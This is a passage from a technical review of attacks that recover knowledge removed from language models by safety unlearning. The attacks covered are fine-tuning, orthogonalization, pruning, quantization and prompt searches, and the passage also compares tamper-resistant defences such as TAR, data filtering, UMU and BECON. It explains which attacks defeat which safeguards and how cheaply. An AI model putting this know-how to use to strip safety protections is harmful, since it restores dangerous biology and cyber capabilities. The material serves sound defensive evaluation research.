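Later tests on WMDP haven't reproduced the large recovery. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, rounded unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B to 4 bits. The NPO model's accuracy stayed at 28%, and the RMU model's went from 27% to 26%. They also found no recovery for either method on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had also found that a model with RMU and 4-bit rounding scored about 27% on biology and cybersecurity combined. Two newer unlearning methods, *KUDA* (2026) and *RA²* (2026), also kept their WMDP results after rounding.

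Fan and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the benchmark and the unlearning method. In their tests on the Harry Potter books, rounding raised the score on questions after NPO from 2.1 to 30.3, but it had no effect after NPO on WMDP. One difference is that models learn the MUSE texts by fine-tuning, while most of their knowledge of biology comes from the original training. The source of the knowledge can't explain everything, though, because Zhang and colleagues also saw scores recover on facts about famous people, which come from the original training too. Rounding raised the score on fill-in-the-blank questions from 46.1 to 64.6 after gradient ascent, compared with 85.9 before unlearning, but only from 46.2 to 48.9 after NPO.

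RMU isn't always safe from rounding either. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the Harry Potter books, rounding raised the recitation score from 14.2 to 50.5. RMU had damaged that model so badly that it scored zero on the material it should have kept, and rounding restored much of that knowledge too. When Fan and colleagues used RMU on the same books, rounding instead lowered the scores for both forgotten and retained knowledge. The outcome seems to depend on how strongly a developer applies a method, so a good result for one RMU model may not hold for another.

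Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that unlearning generally works less well on a model that has already been compressed, so a developer who plans to do both should usually unlearn first. The developer would then need to test the compressed version too, because companies also quantize the models they run for customers. Even someone who can only type prompts may be using a model with rounded weights that differ from the ones the developer tested.

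## Whether the attacks fall into an order of strength

The evidence doesn't support ranking the attacks in a fixed order of strength. Fine-tuning usually recovers more unlearned knowledge than prompts do, but not always, and a direct edit can be the most effective attack on one unlearned model and the least effective on another. A tester therefore can't run only the attack that is usually strongest among those available to the model's users and assume that a model that withstands it will also withstand the others.

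To make the question precise, let R(a, m) be the share of lost accuracy that attack a recovers from model m. Attack a is at least as strong as attack b if

R(a, m) ≥ R(b, m) for every unlearned model m.

The order of strength is *total* if, in every pair of attacks, one recovers at least as much as the other from every model. It is *partial* if this is true of some pairs but not others. If attack A recovers more than attack B from most models but not all, there is only a *tendency* for A to be stronger, and a tester who runs only A will sometimes miss what B would have recovered.

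### Four attacks on the same models

Łucki and colleagues ran prompts, fine-tuning and two direct edits on the same three versions of Zephyr-7B. These are the recovered shares on WMDP-Bio:

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 94% | 51% | 81% |
| Orthogonalization | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Text from an automated prompt search | 70% | 47% | 58% |
| Targeted pruning | 70% | 31% | 62% |

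Orthogonalization is the strongest attack on RMU, which concentrates its suppression in a few layers, but only the third strongest on NPO, which seems to spread its suppression over much of the model.

The three best attacks on NPO, at 45%, 47% and 51%, are too close to rank from this table alone. When a model answers about half of 1,273 questions correctly, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, or 4 points of recovered share.

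The researchers also repeated the tests with chat markers around the questions and on the benchmark's cybersecurity questions. With three methods, two subjects and two formats, there are twelve comparisons for each pair of attacks:

| Comparison | Result | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning beats prompts | 11 of 12 | NPO on biology in the chat format |
| Fine-tuning beats pruning | 11 of 12 | RMU on cybersecurity, by 0.1 points |
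| Orthogonalization beats pruning | 11 of 12 | RMU on cybersecurity, by 0.2 points |
| Fine-tuning beats orthogonalization | 9 of 12 | RMU in three of its four comparisons |
| Orthogonalization beats prompts | 8 of 12 | NPO in all four |
| Pruning beats prompts | 6 of 12 | NPO in all four, DPO on cybersecurity in both formats |

(For the NPO cybersecurity model that orthogonalization at every layer broke, the count uses the result from editing one layer.)

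Pruning and the prompt search show the clearest reversal. On cybersecurity, pruning the RMU model gave an accuracy 6 to 7 points higher than the prompt search. On the NPO models, pruning always scored lower than the prompt search, by 4 to 9 points. Neither attack is stronger in general, so the four attacks, as the researchers ran them, can't be ranked in a single order from weakest to strongest.

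A prompt beat fine-tuning only once, on the NPO biology model in the chat format, where the prompt recovered 55% of the lost accuracy and fine-tuning recovered 49%. The difference amounts to 1.8 points of accuracy, so it could be chance. The twelve comparisons also come from only five models: one RMU model that covers both subjects, two NPO models and two DPO models.

### What each attack had to work with

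The four attacks also had different resources. Łucki and colleagues list what each one requires:

| Attack | Original model | Forget set | What the attacker must control to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not needed | Helps | Weights |
| Orthogonalization | Helps | Helps | Activations |
| Prompt search | Needed | Not needed | The prompt |
| Targeted pruning | Not needed | Helps | Weights |

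Orthogonalization was the strongest attack on RMU only when it used the original model. Without that model, it was about as effective as prompts and pruning and much less effective than fine-tuning. On NPO without the original model, orthogonalization ranked either first or third among the four attacks, depending on the harmless text chosen for comparison.

Anyone who controls the prompt can use the text the prompt search produces, but the researchers needed the original Zephyr-7B to find it. They note that an attacker without the original could fine-tune the unlearned model until the protection was gone and use the resulting model instead. The prompt attack would then depend on a fine-tuning attack that had already succeeded.

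More fine-tuning data can also change the ranking. In both comparisons, the models were fine-tuned on only five forget-set examples. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples completely recovered what all three biology models had lost, which none of the prompts did. The one case in which a prompt beat fine-tuning therefore shows only that a prompt can beat very brief fine-tuning.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

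Che and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and kept eight versions from each method, saved at different stages of training. They also included one unlearned model published by other researchers, for a total of 65.

Five of their attacks changed only the prompt. Two searched for text using gradients, including GCG, and a third searched using how probable the text was. In the fourth, a language model wrote the text, and in the fifth, the researchers wrote it by hand. The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two added small disturbances to its activations, one at the input and one at an inner layer. Another pruned weights with a general-purpose method. The last three fine-tuned the model, one on Wikipedia articles and two on biology papers. Of those two, one trained small added matrices and the other adjusted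 all the weights. Each attack had to work for any question, so it couldn't feed the model particular answers.

To choose one version of each method, they calculated an unlearning score:

score = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 0.25).

MT-Bench, which grades written replies, makes up half of the general ability measure. MMLU and another set of exam questions make up a quarter each. A method that reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to chance without lowering general ability would score 1. RMU lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.06, so its score is (0.44 − 0.06) ÷ 0.45, or 0.84.

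The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best-scoring version of each method, with recovered shares in brackets. Since the accuracies are rounded to whole percentages, the shares could be off by a few points.

| Method | Unlearning score | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% (5%) | 66% (91%) |
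| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% (30%) | 71% (102%) |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.85 | 31% | 32% (3%) | 64% (85%) |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% (18%) | 57% (70%) |
| Representation noising | 0.78 | 29% | 30% (2%) | 65% (88%) |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% (18%) | 64% (84%) |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% (4%) | 67% (93%) |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 0.09 | 28% | 29% (2%) | 36% (19%) |

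For every method, the best tampering attack recovered far more than the best prompt. But a method's resistance to prompts is a poor predictor of its resistance to tampering. With representation rerouting, prompts recovered almost nothing and tampering recovered 91%. RMU was among the methods most vulnerable to prompts, yet it resisted tampering better than any other method except TAR. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, and the TAR model had difficulty producing fluent text.

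Some of the small gains from prompts may not be recovered knowledge. The best prompt also raised the accuracy of the original model, which had no unlearned knowledge to recover, from 70% to 75%, so it probably helped with the test itself. The gains of one or two points on five of the unlearned models could have the same cause. The gains of 7 to 14 points on ELM and the two RMU variants are harder to explain this way.

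Fine-tuning has an advantage on badly damaged models because it can also repair general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* compares models given the same fine-tuning budget, including a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with gradient ascent. Fine-tuning raised that model's accuracy on the forgotten subjects by 16.5 points, but it also raised its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%. Similar repair could account for much of the 93% for gradient difference in the table above, since that model had also lost most of its ability to write. It is less likely to explain the results for representation rerouting or ELM, because those models had kept nearly all of their writing ability.

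#### How little training it took

Che and colleagues report a 16-step limit, but their list of settings includes some runs of 25 and 50 steps. Still, for six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points. For TAR, by contrast, only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised accuracy by more than 10 points.

The prompt attacks did worse despite using more computing. GCG ran the model forward 5,120 to 25,600 times, while the researchers counted 1 to 16 forward passes for fine-tuning. These counts are only a rough guide, because the amount of text per pass varied and each fine-tuning step also requires a backward pass to calculate how to change the weights. Still, the difference is too large for a bigger computing budget to explain fine-tuning's better results. Fine-tuning's advantages were that it could change the weights and, in most runs,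 that it used texts about biology.

### Predicting one attack from another

A tester may care more about whether one attack can stand in for untried attacks than about which attack is strongest. For each of the 65 models, Che and colleagues compared the two attacks that fine-tune the model on biology papers with the five prompt attacks. The better fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 models.

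Some members of the team then worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and ran a private prompt attack that the others couldn't see and that had played no part in this comparison. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, so the number of exceptions rose from one to five. This is a better test of what happens with an unfamiliar attack. Each method had eight versions among the 65 models, so the five exceptions could all come from one method or from several, which would matter to anyone choosing a method.

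The researchers also looked for patterns in which attacks worked on which models. They made a table of accuracy gains, with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation in a table, and found that three patterns accounted for 89% of it. They take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

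This result doesn't establish an order of strength. The analysis first subtracts each attack's average, which removes the differences in how much the attacks recover overall and leaves only which models are unusually vulnerable to each attack. Also, 64 of the 65 models come from eight training runs, and versions from the same run probably have similar weaknesses. Even with this limited variety, one pattern wasn't enough to describe the differences between models. The most important pattern separated the two attacks that fine-tune on biology papers from the other nine, so a model's resistance to these two is partly separate from its resistance to the rest.

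Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, by contrast, tended to work on the same models as the prompt attacks that didn't use gradients, and so did general-purpose pruning. "Fine-tuning" is therefore too broad a category to have one place in an order. Fine-tuning on harmless data can still undo unlearning. Che and colleagues trained on Wikipedia for 50 steps, while Doshi and Cooper Stickland trained on general web pages for up to 1,000 and recovered nearly everything.

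Tampering attacks also helped predict how well the strongest prompt would work. The researchers fitted simple statistical models to the results for all but one unlearning method, then predicted the results for the one left out. When the inputs included tampering attacks, the predictions explained 5 to 10 percentage points more of the variation. Including them didn't help predict how well the average prompt attack would work, because the other prompt attacks were enough.

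The team repeated the comparison on nine chat models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. On all eight, fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five ordinary prompt attacks. But the tampering attacks generally did no better than Cascade, a commercial attack by Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. This suggests that part of fine-tuning's lead depends on which prompt attacks researchers compare it with. It doesn't refute the results for unlearning, because refusal is easier to undo than knowledge is to recover.

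### Why prompts recovered 18% in one study and 70% in another

The best prompt recovered 18% of what RMU had removed in Che and colleagues' tests, compared with 70% in Łucki and colleagues'. This could be because the studies used different base models, each with its own RMU version, and because Łucki and colleagues adapted their search to RMU's noise, which hampers standard GCG. Che and colleagues also limited how long their searches ran and usually report the average result of the gradient-guided ones, which would lower their figure further.

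Diamant and colleagues' results make it possible to check these explanations, because they used the adapted search on both base models:

| Study | Base model | Search | Share recovered from RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Adapted | 70% |
| Diamant and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Adapted | 14% |
| Che and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Standard | 18% |
| Diamant and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Adapted | 7% |

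The two groups that studied Zephyr-7B attacked the same RMU model, published by Li and colleagues, so the difference between 70% and 14% must come from how they ran the search or asked the questions. On Llama-3-8B, the adapted search recovered less than the standard one, but the two groups had each trained their own RMU model, and the one Diamant and colleagues tested had lost much of its general ability.

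These two results for the same model and the same kind of attack are 56 points apart, while the strongest and weakest attacks on that model in Łucki and colleagues' tests were only 31 points apart. How well testers carry out an attack can therefore matter more than which attack they choose. If Łucki and colleagues' search had done only as well as the later one, prompts would have been by far the weakest attack on RMU, and a reader might have concluded that RMU was safe for models that users can only prompt.

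### Comparisons from 2026

Newer comparisons are consistent with fine-tuning tending to recover the most knowledge, but none tests all the attacks on the same unlearned models with equal resources.

The study that comes closest also uses more recent models. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) introduced an unlearning method and compared it with five older ones, including RMU and NPO. They stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a fixed amount, so that no method could look robust just by damaging the model. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning on dangerous texts that didn't overlap with the test questions. In further tests they tried prompts with solved examples, fine-tuning on harmless data and rounding the weights, and report that none of these was stronger than fine-tuning on the dangerous texts.

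Their results for prompts are hard to compare with those for fine-tuning. They chose each method's settings separately for the two attacks, so the results describe different unlearned models. For fine-tuning, they report the probability that the model gives to each token of the correct answer, but for prompts with biology questions they report accuracy. In addition, NPO, one of the older methods, had barely unlearned anything under the strict limit on damage, so there was little to recover. The NPO version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.1% after five solved examples, almost the same as the original model's 51.7%, but this doesn't show that the examples restored much knowledge.

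Sondej and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who knew how it worked. The method avoids the directions in which activations vary most and changes the weights in less prominent ones, so the attacker confined fine-tuning to those. This attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning in all four tests. On biology with Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of a correct token from 1.7% to 3.3%, while the adapted version raised it only to 2.3%. Adapting the attack to the defence greatly improved Łucki and colleagues' prompt search, but it doesn't always help. Testing only the adapted attack here would have overestimated the method's resistance.

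Their analysis of the weights agrees with Xiao and colleagues' explanation of why fine-tuning reverses so many unlearning methods. They ranked the directions in a layer's activations by how much dangerous texts varied along them, then measured how much of each method's change to the weights, within the directions they examined, fell in the top 50. The share was about a third for fine-tuning, 33% to 41% for four older unlearning methods, and about 6% for their own. If this explanation is right, an attack's strength depends on whether it acts where the unlearning acted, which would also explain why orthogonalization works so well on RMU and less well on NPO.

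Prompt attacks have no fixed order of strength either. Diamant and colleagues compared the adapted search, which requires the model's weights, with two conversational attacks that don't. Across two base models, five unlearning methods and two subjects, the search reached the highest accuracy in 17 of 20 cases. In one large exception, on the ELM version of Zephyr-7B, a conversational attack over several turns recovered 70% of the lost biology accuracy, while the search recovered 58%.

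*UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged the weights of several models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. The averaged models stayed about as resistant to jailbreaks and translated questions as individual ones, but their resistance to fine-tuning sometimes improved and sometimes worsened. Resistance to prompts and to fine-tuning can evidently change separately.

### An order of access

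Although particular attacks have no total order, the levels of access do, because each level includes the more limited ones. Let R*(S, m) be the largest share that any attack in the set S can recover from model m. Adding attacks to a set can't lower this maximum, so for every model

R*(prompts, m) ≥ 0 and R*(prompts, m) ≤ R*(fine-tuning service, m) ≤ R*(full weights, m).

An attacker who has the weights can, by definition, do at least as well as one who can only send prompts. This also holds for any fixed budget, because the attacker with the weights can spend all of it on prompts if prompts work best. But this ordering compares only the best possible attack at each level of access. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning, orthogonalization or pruning is stronger, because all three require the weights and so belong to the same level. The experiments show at most tendencies among them.

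The best result among the attacks testers tried is only a lower bound on R*, which limits what they can infer from one level of access to another. If a prompt recovers 70% of the lost knowledge, someone with the weights can recover at least 70%, even if every tampering attack in the test did worse. But if fine-tuning recovers only 10%, a prompt might still recover more, because the fine-tuning may have been too brief or used the wrong data. For the NPO biology model in the chat format, for example, a tester who relied on fine-tuning on five examples would have put the recoverable share at 49%, when a prompt could recover at least 55%.

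For most unlearning methods, the best single attack for a tester to run is fine-tuning on texts close to the forgotten subject. It also takes little enough compute to repeat with different data and longer training. For RMU, a developer should also test with orthogonalization, which recovered slightly more than fine-tuning from the biology model in both formats. Orthogonalization works best with access to the original model, which the developer already has.

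## Methods designed to withstand fine-tuning

Fine-tuning undoes most unlearning partly because the usual unlearning losses don't measure how the model responds to later training. RMU's loss, for example, depends only on the activations during unlearning, so a model that would regain the knowledge after ten training steps can score as well as one that never would. Some researchers have therefore aimed for *tamper resistance*, which is how much effort it takes to restore knowledge when the attacker can change the model itself. They have tried simulating the attack during training, finding weights that can change slightly with little effect, choosing more carefully what to disrupt inside the model, and never teaching the model the dangerous material.

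### Rehearsing the attack

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, has this loss in simplified form:

L_TAR = average of L_forget(θ + Δ) over the simulated attacks + λ·L_retain(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, Δ for the change a simulated attack makes to them, and λ for the importance of keeping other knowledge. Ordinary unlearning would use L_forget(θ), which is low if the model lacks the knowledge now, whereas TAR's version is low only if the model still lacks it after the attack.

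The simulated attacks need to resemble real ones. If they are too short, a longer attack may still succeed. But longer simulations take more compute, because every round of training contains a whole attack. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was delicate, took a lot of compute, and had damaged models and often failed in earlier tests.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem. TAR's retain loss is computed on θ, the weights without the simulated attack, so it measures whether the model keeps its existing abilities but not whether it can still learn. A model that hardly responds to any training would do well on this measure and resist attacks, but it would be of little use to people who want to adapt an open model to their own work.

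### Settling where small changes matter little

Sharpness-aware NPO replaces the simulated attack with a calculation. Instead of lowering NPO's loss at the current weights, it lowers the highest loss within a small distance ρ of them:

L_sharp = max of L_NPO(θ + δ) over all changes δ no longer than ρ.

The worst small change points straight up the slope of the loss, so this is approximately

L_sharp ≈ L_NPO(θ) + ρ·‖∇L_NPO(θ)‖.

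The second term penalizes a steep slope. Training should therefore lead to a flat region, where small changes to the weights in any direction restore little of what was unlearned. This takes much less compute than simulating an attack, but Li, Tao and colleagues point out that it doesn't follow the changes that build up over many steps of fine-tuning. Those changes may move the weights beyond the flat region to where the slope is steep.

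Sharpness-aware training has had mixed results. Xiao and colleagues found that it sometimes reduced recovery slightly, but often reduced general ability too. Li, Tao and colleagues compared it with plain NPO on two small models and two sets of forgotten facts. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the facts, the sharpness-aware models recovered 3 to 4 points more of the remaining facts in all four comparisons.

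### Choosing what to disrupt

Xiao and colleagues had found that unlearning mostly changes the few directions in which activations vary most, and that fine-tuning soon reverses those changes. Their minor-components method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes these directions from the activations before calculating the loss:

P(h) = h − Σ (h·v_k) v_k, summed over k = 0 to K − 1.

The vector h holds the activations for one token, v₀ is the direction of the average activation on forget-set text, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the directions in which activations vary most. The version based on RMU then uses

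L_forget = average of ‖P(M(t)) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of forget-set texts.

If training shifts the activations along one of the removed directions, P(M(t)) stays the same, so the loss doesn't fall. Training can lower the loss only by shifting the activations along the less prominent directions, and fine-tuning is slower to reverse those shifts.

Xiao and colleagues tested MCU with Deeb and Roger's procedure, in which the attacker retrains the model on four fifths of the questions and is tested on the rest. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which turns the output of a model's multilayer perceptrons at right angles to the original output. They also tried it alongside an older technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which takes the most prominent directions out of each weight update rather than out of the loss. On WMDP-Bio, Llama-3.1-8B scored as follows:

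| Method | MMLU | WMDP-Bio: before → after retraining | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 85% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 60.3% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 81% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 18% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 64.5% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 9% |

MCU contributes little of the combination's improvement here. It barely helps on its own, while CIR alone prevents most of the recovery. The difference between 29.7% and 26.4% could be chance, because the last fifth of the benchmark contains at most 255 questions, which gives a standard error of nearly 3 points. MCU made a clearer difference when added to RMU and CIR, lowering post-retraining accuracy from 47.6% to 39.5%. On cybersecurity, adding it to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered accuracy from 37.2% to 31.6%.

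To test their explanation, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead of the most prominent ones. Accuracy after retraining was then higher, at 37.6% on cybersecurity and 29.7% on biology. This supports their explanation, though again only weakly for biology. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Leaving out the average direction v₀ raised the biology score after retraining to 35.4%, a worse result than without MCU.

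If their theory is right, MCU may only delay an attacker, because a direction with a hundredth of another's variance should take about a hundred times as many steps to restore. Xiao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning could fail to restore these directions at all, because the training signals in them differ from one text to another and tend to cancel out. Testing this would require a much longer attack.

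### What a single learning rate can hide

The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the weights. If a tester sets it very low, a model may seem to resist fine-tuning because its weights have hardly moved.

In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They used protected models that other researchers had already published, so the results can't be due to mistakes in reproducing the methods. They fine-tuned each model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions at five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest. They counted the steps until the model answered more than 60% of 255 other questions correctly, up to a limit of 510 steps, and repeated each test three times.

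The table gives the average number of steps to 60%, with the final accuracy in brackets where a model didn't get there:

| Model | Starting accuracy | Lowest rate | 5 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | not reached (50.6%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
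| Sharpness-aware NPO | 27.5% | not reached (45.6%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered model | 40.8% | not tested | not tested | not reached (47.6%) | 126 |

At the lowest rate, seven of the nine unlearning methods in the full comparison never reached 60%. TAR gained less than two points in 510 steps, so a developer who had tested only this rate could have reported almost perfect resistance. At five times that rate, TAR lasted 126 steps. At the highest rate, none of the nine methods lasted longer than 66 steps on average.

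The highest learning rate doesn't always undo unlearning fastest. Sharpness-aware NPO lasted 63 steps at that rate but only 43 at a third of it, and an attacker would use whichever worked faster. Plain NPO lasted 40 steps against its fastest attack, so sharpness-aware training added almost nothing. Accuracy seems to have been recorded only every ten steps, so small differences, such as ELM's 20 steps and RMU's 23, mean little.

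Some of the increase in accuracy probably comes from practice with the questions. Even the untreated model, which had nothing to relearn, rose from 48.2% to 60.9% in ten steps. O'Brien and colleagues measured 72.4% for the chat version of the same model without this training, so Rosati and colleagues' way of asking the questions evidently lowers scores at first. The untreated model's ten steps are therefore a better baseline than zero. TAR makes the attack take about six times as long as that, but the attack is still very short.

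Learning rate isn't the only choice that matters. Rosati and colleagues report that optimizers which take the curvature of the loss into account also undo earlier defences very easily. (Their own defence, SpecDef, makes fine-tuning unstable, but they also show how to get around it.)

### Never teaching the dangerous material

The filtered model lasted longest in the re-test. It comes from O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* experiments with filtered training data.

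The researchers had a language model list technical terms from the papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set, which produced 6,178 terms. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was between 8% and 9% of all documents. A weaker version used the same rule for most of training. In the last stage, which used the best and most specialized texts, they used a small classifier to check each flagged document and kept many harmless ones. Even when they used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

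They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The models had the same design and amount of training, so the experiment compares a model that learned the material with one that didn't, a comparison most unlearning experiments lack.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | 868 harder questions | Without seeing the options | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
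| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

For the test without options, O'Brien and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own and counted the most probable as its choice. Guessing would score 25%, so the filtered models seem to have had almost none of the knowledge this test measures. Their higher scores with the options visible probably reflect skill at multiple choice. Extra practice on questions from other subjects raised each kind of model's score by only about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain why the filtered models scored below the unfiltered one.

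#### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking (representation rerouting). They also tried combining circuit breaking with *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs the model's activations to bring out unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them. Latent adversarial training resembles TAR, except that the simulated attacker changes activations instead of weights.

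They fine-tuned all the models on two passes through the 24,453 papers in the forget set, which took 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens. In the ten earlier studies they list, the longest attacks ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and four of them stopped at 20 or fewer. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models protected by circuit breaking.

This attack tests how quickly a model can learn. The papers include those the benchmark's questions are based on, so the attacker teaches the filtered model the subject from good material. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles is a better test for hidden knowledge. That fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as expected if those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

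The attack was also limited. O'Brien and colleagues report only one learning rate, and they averaged four runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best one. They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many. A run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to do 100 steps could probably do thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect.

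#### Why the same model fell after 126 steps

A model that withstood 10,000 steps in one test reached 60% after 126 in another. The tests differed in almost every respect:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | 24,453 research papers | 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions with answers |
| Longest attack | 10,000 steps | 510 steps |
| Learning rates, compared with the re-test's lowest | 20 times | 10 and 30 times |
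| Test questions | 868 that are harder to guess, and a test without options | 255 from the whole benchmark |
| Comparison model | The same model without filtering | Llama-3.1-8B |

The training material may matter most. The filtered model can't have recovered knowledge from papers it was never trained on, and its score of 60% is well above the 52.8% that the unfiltered model scored after training on them. It must therefore have learned something else from practice on the benchmark's own questions. It may have learned new facts, because some of the questions overlap in content. It may also have learned the benchmark's quirks, because the re-test, unlike O'Brien and colleagues' main test, included the 405 questions that models can guess from the options alone.

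The learning rate also mattered. The filtered model reached only 47.6% at half the rate O'Brien and colleagues used, but passed 60% at one and a half times that rate. They tested only one rate, so their result may overstate how long the model would withstand an attacker who tried several.

The untreated Llama model's ten steps are also a poor baseline for the filtered model, because Llama had far more training and started with more knowledge of biology. To measure what filtering contributes, a tester would have to fine-tune the filtered model's unfiltered counterpart on the same questions. The 126 steps show that someone with suitable questions can raise a filtered model's score quickly, but not that the knowledge was already in the model.

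#### What filtering doesn't prevent

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general behaviour. They tested a smaller model that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt.

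Training filtered models on rewritten papers full of false biology gave no convincing extra protection and often raised their scores on the benchmark. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models more sensitive to biological terms and so better at guessing.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when the prompt supplies it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and had a language model write a difficult question about each. They asked every question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one.

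So a prompt can succeed where extensive fine-tuning fails. Access to the weights still gives an attacker more options than access to prompts alone, because someone who has the weights can also put a document in the prompt. But the success of such prompts limits the protection that filtering can guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the document could read it without the model's help. That is less reassuring if the person wouldn't understand the document, or if the model searches the web on its own and finds papers that the person didn't know about.

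Models protected by circuit breaking often failed to answer even when given the answer, presumably because circuit breaking disrupts activations on dangerous text regardless of where the text comes from. Combining it with filtering also improved resistance to prompts containing solved examples and to disturbances to the model's activations.

None of the defences tested survived fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied, probably because fine-tuning removes circuit breaking and filtering doesn't stop the model from using information in the prompt. An attacker with the weights can therefore get past both protections, but someone limited to prompts can't remove circuit breaking by fine-tuning.

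A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from a model that has little sensitive knowledge but can use information in the documents it is given. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model consult a database of sensitive research only when it is answering trusted users.

### Two methods from late 2026

Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), which Li, Tao and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses the problem they found in TAR. Like TAR, it simulates an attack, but it records the resulting change Δ and applies it to both the protected model and a frozen copy made before the protection. Training then suppresses the forgotten facts in the protected model and keeps its predictions on retain-set text close to those of the changed copy. The loss doesn't penalize ordinary learning, because it appears in both models.

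Researchers added UMU to three unlearning methods and tested it on facts about invented authors and real people, using models with 3 and 4 billion weights. With UMU, fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten facts recovered 28.8 points less on average than without it. UMU also raised the models' accuracy after learning a new task by 3.5 points.

One comparison shows why the frozen copy needs the same change. A Llama model that had unlearned the invented authors with gradient difference scored 82.0% after training to classify news articles. With rehearsal but an unchanged frozen copy, it scored only 78.9%, and with UMU it scored 85.2%. The last two versions resisted recovery about equally well, so a test of resistance alone would have missed the lower score.

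UMU reduces recovery but doesn't always make it small. For RMU on the invented authors, UMU lowered the score after the attack from 88.0 to 52.3 out of 100. The attack was also very small, using only four of the 40 questions to be forgotten.

In November, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, introduced BECON, which tries to leave the attacker on a plateau. It takes the loss that an attacker would try to lower, L_attack, and penalizes how much one small step would reduce it:

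L_attack(θ) − L_attack(θ − ρ·∇L_attack / ‖∇L_attack‖) ≈ ρ·‖∇L_attack‖.

Sharpness-aware NPO also penalizes the slope of a loss, but it uses the developer's own loss. BECON also makes the curvature of the attacker's loss much greater in some directions than in others, which can slow training.

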